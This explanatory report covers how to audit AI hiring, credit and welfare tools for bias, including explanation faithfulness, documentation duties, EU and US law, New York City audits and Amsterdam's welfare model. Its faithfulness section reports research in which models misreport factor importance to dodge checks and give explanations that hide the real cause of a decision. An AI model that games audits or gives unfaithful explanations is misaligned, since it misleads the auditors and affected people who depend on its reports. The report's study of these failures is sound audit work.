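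The most encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its other decisions. They gave 18 models cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

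gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because they make a quarter fewer errors. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, explaining that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

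This is consistent with the findings on hidden factors, because an explanation that correctly describes the role of experience will help an observer predict most decisions even if it omits a four-point effect of race. High average usefulness is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is complete. Language models can also give different reasons for the same decision on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that auditors should not treat a single run as conclusive.

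### Checking the factors that an explanation leaves out

An auditor who can run only a few tests might check only the factors that the model reports as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rewards leaving factors out of the explanation.

In this set-up, the model reports how much each factor mattered, from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces a factor several times and measures how often the answer changes. The model loses points equal to the squared difference between its report and the measurement. Suppose a factor's true influence is 0.5 and the auditor makes three replacements. Even if the model honestly reports 0.5, it loses 0.5 × 0.5/3, or about 0.08 points, on average, because three replacements can't measure the influence exactly. If the number of checks depends on the reported importance, the model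 can avoid the check and lose no points by reporting 0.

A simulated agent that maximised its points under this rule reported that 36.9% of the factors had no influence when they did. A bonus for each reported factor made it exaggerate irrelevant factors instead. When the checks didn't depend on the report, all its reports were truthful. When 10% of the checks were spread evenly over all factors and the rest depended on the report, about 98% of its reports were truthful.

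These percentages describe a program built to exploit the rule. Five commercial language models behaved similarly when Zhang and colleagues gave them a table of the points for each choice, but much less so when the models had to work out the incentive themselves. The precaution is still worthwhile because a provider could train a model to do well on a known audit, and it costs nothing extra. If the budget allows 50 tests of the screening tool's reasons, the auditor could reserve at least five for inputs picked at random, and also test any protected characteristics or suspected proxies that the reasons never mention.

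### Testing explanations with people

An accurate explanation may not help the person who receives it. The auditor can test whether readers can predict the system's decisions, notice its mistakes and successfully contest a decision.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw its answer to a related question, first without an explanation and then with one. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth consider this a modest benefit, but it could also be seen as a warning that explanations can raise users' confidence much more than their accuracy.

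The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct guess. A language model asked to make the same predictions agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues used other models as predictors, so the gains they measured may not carry over to people.

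Someone who can predict a system's decisions may still miss its errors. To test whether explanations help people spot errors, the auditor could prepare application files and plant a realistic mistake in half of them, such as a certificate that the software failed to read. Some readers would see only the decision, and others would also see the explanation. The auditor would then compare how many planted mistakes each group found and how often each group suspected a mistake in a correct file. As with pass rates, the auditor would need about 385 readers per group to detect a difference between 40% and 50% in the share of mistakes found, if each reader judged one file with a mistake.

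To test whether people can contest a decision, the auditor can ask readers of the explanation to write an appeal, then correct whatever they identify and rerun the tool. The explanation has failed if readers mostly challenge things that made no difference to the result. The readers should resemble real applicants, including people who read the language less fluently, rather than recruiters or engineers, who already know what the tool is likely to get wrong.

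### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A readable model such as a points card needs no separate explanation, so nobody has to choose a baseline, and no language model can reverse the direction of a factor's effect when describing it. Rudin also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data are meaningful and well organised.

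The usual reply is that readable models make more mistakes, and those mistakes also harm people. Pratama and Tseng's results support this. They compared their complex model with logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs, on 6,517 loans. Logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers and missed 473 defaults, while the complex model wrongly flagged 40 and missed 364.

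The only readable model in that comparison was one of the simplest, so a better one might have closed much of the gap. Extra complexity also helped little beyond a standard random forest, which combines many decision trees. The random forest wrongly flagged 44 good borrowers and missed 370 defaults, almost the same as the researchers' combination of five models.

A points card can't score a CV directly, but a provider could use a language model to extract the facts from the CV and a points card to make the decision. The auditor would then need to test only the extraction, and applicants could check the extracted facts themselves.

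For the screening tool, the auditor could ask the provider to train a good readable model on the same data and report both models' errors for each group. If the errors differ little, the provider has little reason to keep the opaque model.

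## What must be documented and disclosed

It helps to divide the record of an audit into four documents for different readers. A regulator can't check a training dataset by reading the letter sent to one rejected applicant, who in turn has little use for a table of confidence intervals.

| Document | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset record | Provider | Source and dates of the records; who labelled them and by what rule; counts for each group and for the combinations that matter; the reference distribution and how the data compare with it; missing values, filters and deletions; unsuitable uses |
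| Model record | Provider | Version and date; intended use and population; inputs, including parts from other vendors; what the label measured; recommended cut-off; selection and error rates for each group, with the number of cases; explanation method and baseline; known faults; changes since the last version |
| Audit report | Auditor | Who paid; the auditor's access; population and sample; missing group labels; measures, and the date on which the auditor chose them; results and their uncertainty; limits; conclusion |
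| Reasons for a decision | Deployer | The tool's part in the decision; the facts it used about this person; the main factors and their direction; a change that would have altered the result; how to correct a mistake or ask for human review |

All four should give the tool's version number. If the provider updated the model in March and the audit used records from January, readers need to know that the audit covers an older version.

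### Datasheets and model cards

The dataset record grew out of *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018. The paper proposed that datasets come with a datasheet, like the ones electronics manufacturers supply to list a component's characteristics and recommended uses. The datasheet's questions cover why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, and who will maintain it. The model record comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. A model card describes a model's intended uses and gives the model's results separately for each group and for combinations of groups.

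Most of the evidence on how completely people fill in these documents comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed all 7,433 dataset cards on the site. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had complete cards, compared with only 7.9% of datasets with no downloads.

Dataset documentation tends to lack the information a bias auditor would look for first. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards. About two-thirds had at least some content in the sections that describe the dataset and its structure. Only 17% had any on how the dataset was created, and 9% had any on considerations for its use, the section of the card template that covers known biases.

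Model cards have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that, in a sample of 100 cards, over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that the information was often vague, and that cards on Hugging Face rarely discussed ethical considerations. Cards from companies tended to include more. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that the most downloaded models had longer cards, although a long card can still omit the results for each group.

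Many people share their work on Hugging Face for free, so these percentages may not hold for companies that sell hiring tools. But the pattern is probably common, because describing a model's architecture is easy, whereas finding out who is missing from the data takes work and may embarrass the provider. An auditor should report a blank section as a finding. For example, if the provider's datasheet doesn't explain how the old applications got their labels, the report should state that the provider could not supply this information.

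### A short audit report

Suppose the employer's log for January to March 2027 contains 1,050 applications. The applicants stated their group in 1,000 of them, and those have the same results as in earlier sections. The other 50 have no group label. The main entries in the report could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and access | Version 3.2, with a cut-off of 0.5. The employer paid for the audit. The auditor took the records from the live log and checked the total against the job boards' counts. |
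| Population | Everyone who submits an application in 2027 for one of the employer's twenty types of job in Dublin, through the careers page or two job boards, counted once for each job. |
| Sample | All 1,050 applications from January to March. |
| Missing labels | 50 applications (4.8%), of which the tool passed 20. |
| Selection rates | A: 240 of 600 (40%). B: 90 of 300 (30%). C: 30 of 100 (30%). The impact ratio is 0.75 for both B and C. |
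| Gap from group A (95% interval) | B: 10 points (3.5 to 16.5). C: 10 points (about 0 to 20). The audit plan set a tolerance of 5 points. |
| Suitable applicants rejected | A: 50 of 250 (20%). B: 30 of 100 (30%). C: 9 of 30 (30%). Recruiters judged suitability without seeing the scores. |
| Paired test | With names typical of A, 38% of 1,000 past applications passed. With names typical of B, 36% did (interval for the gap: 0.5 to 3.5 points). |
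| Explanations | In 200 random rejections, replacing the main stated factor with its baseline value moved the score by at least 0.05 in 170 cases (85%; interval 79% to 89%). |
| Effect of missing labels | Depending on which groups the 50 belong to, B's gap is between 3.7 and 14.7 points. C could be anywhere from 18.9 points behind A to 3.6 points ahead. |
| Limits | The sample covers only three months and gives no separate results for each type of job. Recruiters' judgements of suitability may themselves be biased. |
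| Conclusion | The tool passed group B less often than group A, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap among applicants who stated their group. The audit can't determine whether the gap exceeds 5 points. For group C, the information is insufficient. The tool reacts to names, but this effect is probably too small to explain B's gap. |

The gap would be 3.7 points if all 20 unlabelled applicants who passed were from group B and all 30 who failed were from group A. That is unlikely, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

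The employer may want a simpler conclusion, such as "compliant" or "free from bias", but the auditor can give one only against a stated criterion. For instance, the tool fails the four-fifths rule for both groups, but it could still meet the 5-point tolerance.

### What providers must document under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes much of the dataset record and the model record compulsory for high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Providers must prepare technical documentation before they put a system on the market, and keep it up to date, as the European Commission's *Article 11* page sets out. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents. The most useful for a bias audit are:

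- datasheets on the training data, including where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the provider's assumptions about the people on whom it intends the system to be used
- the system's accuracy for specific groups, as well as its expected overall accuracy
- the metrics the provider used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
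- changes to the system over its lifetime.

Annex IV sets no limit on how much accuracy may differ between groups. It requires providers to describe the main characteristics of the test data, but doesn't specifically require the number of cases behind each group's accuracy figure. A provider might therefore report 80% accuracy for group C without mentioning that it tested only 40 people from that group.

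Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. The 2026 amendments extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. These companies could include many sellers of hiring tools. Until the form exists, nobody can tell how much detail on bias it will keep.

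The technical documentation is for regulators, not the public. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, so nobody outside the company may ever read the file unless an authority asks for it. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can request it through the national authority that supervises AI systems. A private auditor has no equivalent right and must get access by contract.

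Employers get a shorter document, the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and, where relevant, how to keep and interpret its logs. But the provider has to include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A provider would struggle to argue that such figures are inappropriate for a hiring tool. Even so, an employer should require them in its contract, along with the number of people each figure is based on.

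### What an affected person can find out

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* page specifies "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

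The GDPR already provides a similar right for automated decisions. In Case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment, as published by BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the assessment had led to her rejection.

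An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed much more, including her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have had to list scores from the same calculation for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The German site datenschutz notizen notes that abstract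 explanations and general principles aren't enough either.

Companies can't refuse access merely by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws like Austria's, which excluded access as a general rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" matter for an audit because a clear explanation that misdescribes the tool would not meet this standard. The customer had no practical way to discover such an error herself. Faithfulness tests can provide evidence of whether an explanation matches the tool, although the ruling doesn't require companies to run them.

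The GDPR right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case, the court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The right probably covers the screening tool's rejections, since no recruiter reads applications that score below 0.5. A recruiter's decision to reject someone the tool passed may fall outside the GDPR right, but Article 86 could still cover it if the recruiter used the score.

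For an applicant with two years of experience, no certificate and a score of 0.30, the reasons could read:

> An automated tool rejected your application before a recruiter read it. The tool recorded two years of relevant experience and no certificate. It would have passed you with six years of experience, but adding only a certificate would not have changed the result. If we have missed a job or a certificate, you can reply with the details and a recruiter will review your application.

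The employer should check the statement about six years using the version of the tool that made the decision, and have a recruiter ready to do the review.

### When the EU duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules on classification, documentation and instructions for use will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

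Systems already on the market get a large exemption. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to that tool unless its design later changes significantly. Under the European Union's regulation, the provider can keep selling copies of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Hiring tools change often, so whether a tool stays exempt will depend on which updates count as significant design changes.

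The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the postponed chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as its start date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027. Applicants who want an explanation before then have a stronger legal basis under the GDPR.

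Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed the quality management standard (EN 18286) as published. The standards on bias (prEN 18283), transparency (prEN 18229-2) and datasets were still in development. A quality management standard can help a provider decide who checks for bias and who signs the report, but not which measures of disparity to use.

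### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The AI company xAI sued the state, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April 2026. Three days later, a federal court suspended enforcement at the request of both xAI and Colorado's attorney general, according to the National Law Review.

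In May 2026 the state replaced the act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the discrimination duties that xAI's lawsuit mainly challenged, which makes many of the company's claims moot. It doesn't require a bias test. Developers and deployers can still be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, as the Colorado General Assembly (2026) noted while considering the bill.

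The new law does require deployers to tell people that they use an automated tool in decisions about jobs, credit, housing and several other areas. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The person can then correct factual errors and request a human review. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out that people can't demand corrections to opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could therefore correct a record that omits a certificate, but not a score that she considers too low.

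Developers must also give deployers documentation. The version the state senate passed required it to cover the tool's intended uses, the categories of training data, known limitations and risks, and instructions for human review, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. This is much less than Annex IV requires, and the list doesn't include results for each group.

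Some important details depend on the attorney general's rules. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, and the draft rules of 11 August 2026 propose standards for when a tool does so, what an explanation must contain and what counts as meaningful human review. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October, and the office must adopt the final rules before 1 January 2027 (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The August draft was open to revision, so deployers should check the final text.

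### California

California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's privacy law and apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. They cover tools that make significant decisions without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules would cover the screening tool when it rejects people whose applications no recruiter reads.

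The business must notify applicants before it uses the tool. Applicants also have a right to an explanation of how the tool processed their information, what it produced and how the business used the result. They have to request this explanation, whereas deployers in Colorado must send one after every adverse outcome.

The privacy rules give employers a reason to test for bias, although they don't impose a general requirement to do so. A business must normally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer. It can avoid this duty for a tool that only assesses people's ability to do a job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception would be wise to have test results to support it.

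California's separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, add another incentive to test for bias. They don't require a test either, but they treat whether one was done as relevant in discrimination claims.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse a credit application to state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender must name the main factors, such as a short credit history, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. This duty applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, but it doesn't require the lender to test for bias.

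Even accurate letters to all 70 rejected applicants from group C wouldn't show that the tool passed applicants from group A more often. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires a bias audit.

| Law | Bias test | Explanation to the person | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers must check for bias and document their measures; no pass mark | On request | Yes |
| GDPR | No specific test | On request, for solely automated decisions | Yes |
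| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Yes |
| California privacy rules | No, but one exemption depends on the tool not discriminating | On request | Yes, before use |
| US credit law | No | Specific reasons for a refusal | Of the refusal, not of the tool |

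## How audits have worked in New York City and Amsterdam

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, and employers there have published enough audits to show what such a law produces. Amsterdam's tests of a model for finding incorrect welfare applications were far more thorough than New York's law would require, and the city abandoned the model after a live trial.

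### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An employer may not use a covered tool unless the tool has had one within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection settled the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), and the city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Under the rule, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity.

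If groups A, B and C were three of those categories, the employer with the screening tool would publish impact ratios of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.75. It could keep using the tool, because the law sets no pass mark. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that a bad result doesn't require the employer to take any specific action. Laws against discrimination still apply, but another agency enforces the city's version. The audit only has to cover sex and ethnicity, so it can leave out age, disability and other characteristics.

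For tools that only produce scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the highest scorers, who include 20 people from one group and 10 from the other, the ratio at the actual cut-off is 0.5.

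The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The summary gives the number of applicants, rates and ratios for each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose group is unknown. At least ten business days before it uses the tool, the employer must also notify applicants who live in the city. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

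### The rules on data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants. These can come from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

Pooling data from several employers provides more cases from small groups, but it can hide what happens at one employer. Suppose one employer passes 450 of 900 applicants from each of two groups. A second sets a higher cut-off and passes 40 of 100 from one group and 20 of 100 from the other. The pooled rates are 49% and 47%, so both employers could publish an impact ratio of 0.96, even though the second employer's own ratio is 0.5.

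If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rule defines as any data that aren't historical. In its 2023 FAQ, the department let the auditor decide what counts as statistically significant, and it set no standards for test data. But the published summary must explain why the auditor didn't use historical data, and describe where the test data came from and how they were generated.

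The department also bars auditors from inferring applicants' groups, which avoids errors from guessing ethnicity based on names and addresses. But if an employer has never asked applicants for their ethnicity, its audit may reveal nothing about how the tool treated those applicants.

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and rate. The department's worked example has 2,571 applicants, and its only impact ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for 17 Native American women. They make up 0.7% of the data, so an auditor could have left their ratio out. The ratio is also very unstable, because it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected eight of the 17 women instead of seven.

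### What the published audits contained

New York City keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for those published between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some of the other employers may have stopped using the audited tool.

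In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A full audit has 23 ratios, and some cover very few people, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women. When the researchers treated the results by sex, by ethnicity and by the two combined as separate sets, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those cases, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The others had no clear pattern.

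The rule compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it, and in 62% they couldn't identify the job.

The ratios are harder to interpret because some applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown in 83% of the audits. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Depending on which groups they belong to, up to 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, or up to 28% if their mix of groups matches that of the other applicants. These figures are upper bounds, so they don't show that the tools had such disparities. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for applicants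 whose sex or ethnicity is unknown, which would narrow the range.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the source was unclear in the rest. Some of the test data were useless. In at least one case, a random-number function rather than the tool produced the applicants' scores, so they would be about equal for every group however biased the tool was. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

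JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audit reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seemed to share some underlying results. The rule may allow employers to pool data this way, but an applicant to one of these companies couldn't tell how much of the data came from that company.

Some organisations nonetheless drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' groups were unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This could be because employers choose lenient auditors or because they don't publish failures.

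### Why a missing audit doesn't prove non-compliance

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices, as job seekers might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The screening tool would be covered in New York because it rejects people whose applications no recruiter reads. It would be exempt if a recruiter read every application and treated the score as one of several equal factors, but an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives the score.

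Some employers appear to have used this freedom. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several clients of one lawyer put their audits aside after the department published the final definition, because they judged that people were involved enough in their decisions.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may:

- not use such a tool
- not know about the law
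- have decided that its tool is exempt
- still be looking for an auditor
- have done an audit and withheld the results
- have notified applicants by email or post instead of online
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

They call this "null compliance" because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. An employer with a bad result also has a financial reason not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

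The published results don't describe hiring tools in the city as a whole, because employers with poor results have the most to gain from deciding that their tools are exempt. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios that the student study collected were above 0.8. This is compatible with the finding that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. If 4% of ratios are low and each audit has 23 ratios, about 60% of audits would contain at least one low ratio, assuming the ratios are independent.

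### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

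The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company could account for several. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Both reviews started from companies that researchers already knew had published an audit, so neither could find an employer that had published nothing.

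The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the annual deadline, use the city's technology experts and ask for demonstrations of tools. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It refused to research why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state had found.

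Those refusals leave the main weakness in place. Applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them, let alone whether the law covers it, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. It is also disputed how much the department could do on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement, while Wright and colleagues say it gives the department no proactive powers of investigation. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced the ones with duplicated results.)

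Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025. The city has since passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had strong reasons to be careful. A Dutch government algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. In 2019, the city began designing its own model, Smart Check, to replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Wrongly flagging people can harm them, because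 investigators may demand bank statements, visit their homes and delay payments.

Amsterdam chose a type of model whose workings people can read. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had objected to some of the inputs first proposed, including age. The council also opposed the whole project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

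Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, the journalism organisation that examined the model, points out in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that these cases bore little resemblance to the intended population. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

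### Who was wrongly flagged

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
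|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged under the city's measure (second row) and 70% more likely under the false positive rate (third row). Under the last measure, the model was wrong more often about Dutch applicants.

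The measures disagree because the two groups had different base rates. The figures imply that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data to be worth investigating. The city's measure divides the number of wrongful investigations by the size of the whole group, so a group with fewer blameless applicants appears to be treated better. The city chose this measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But someone whose application is in order would probably care more about the false positive rate, which showed a much larger gap.

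The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality and outcome. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had been worth investigating and Western applicants who hadn't, and more weight to the other two groups. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the last row of the table grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city hadn't checked its model for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart,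 who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could also leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants.

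Some of this reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero. If the model wrongly flagged more people overall, the same 22% relative difference would be stronger evidence of a real gap.

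Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary of the city's evaluation, the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The comparison was difficult because the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, leaving no caseworker decisions from the same period.

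The model probably flagged too many applicants because it was trained on data in which most cases needed investigating, which made its cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the cut-off might have fixed that, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The project manager wanted to test the model for about another year, but accepted that the city couldn't "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council later agreed. He said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

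No sample could have proved the model free of discrimination. If the city had set a tolerance in advance, the manager could have worked out whether another year of applications would be enough to tell if the model met it. At the pilot's pace, a year of applications would have narrowed the interval above by a third to a half.

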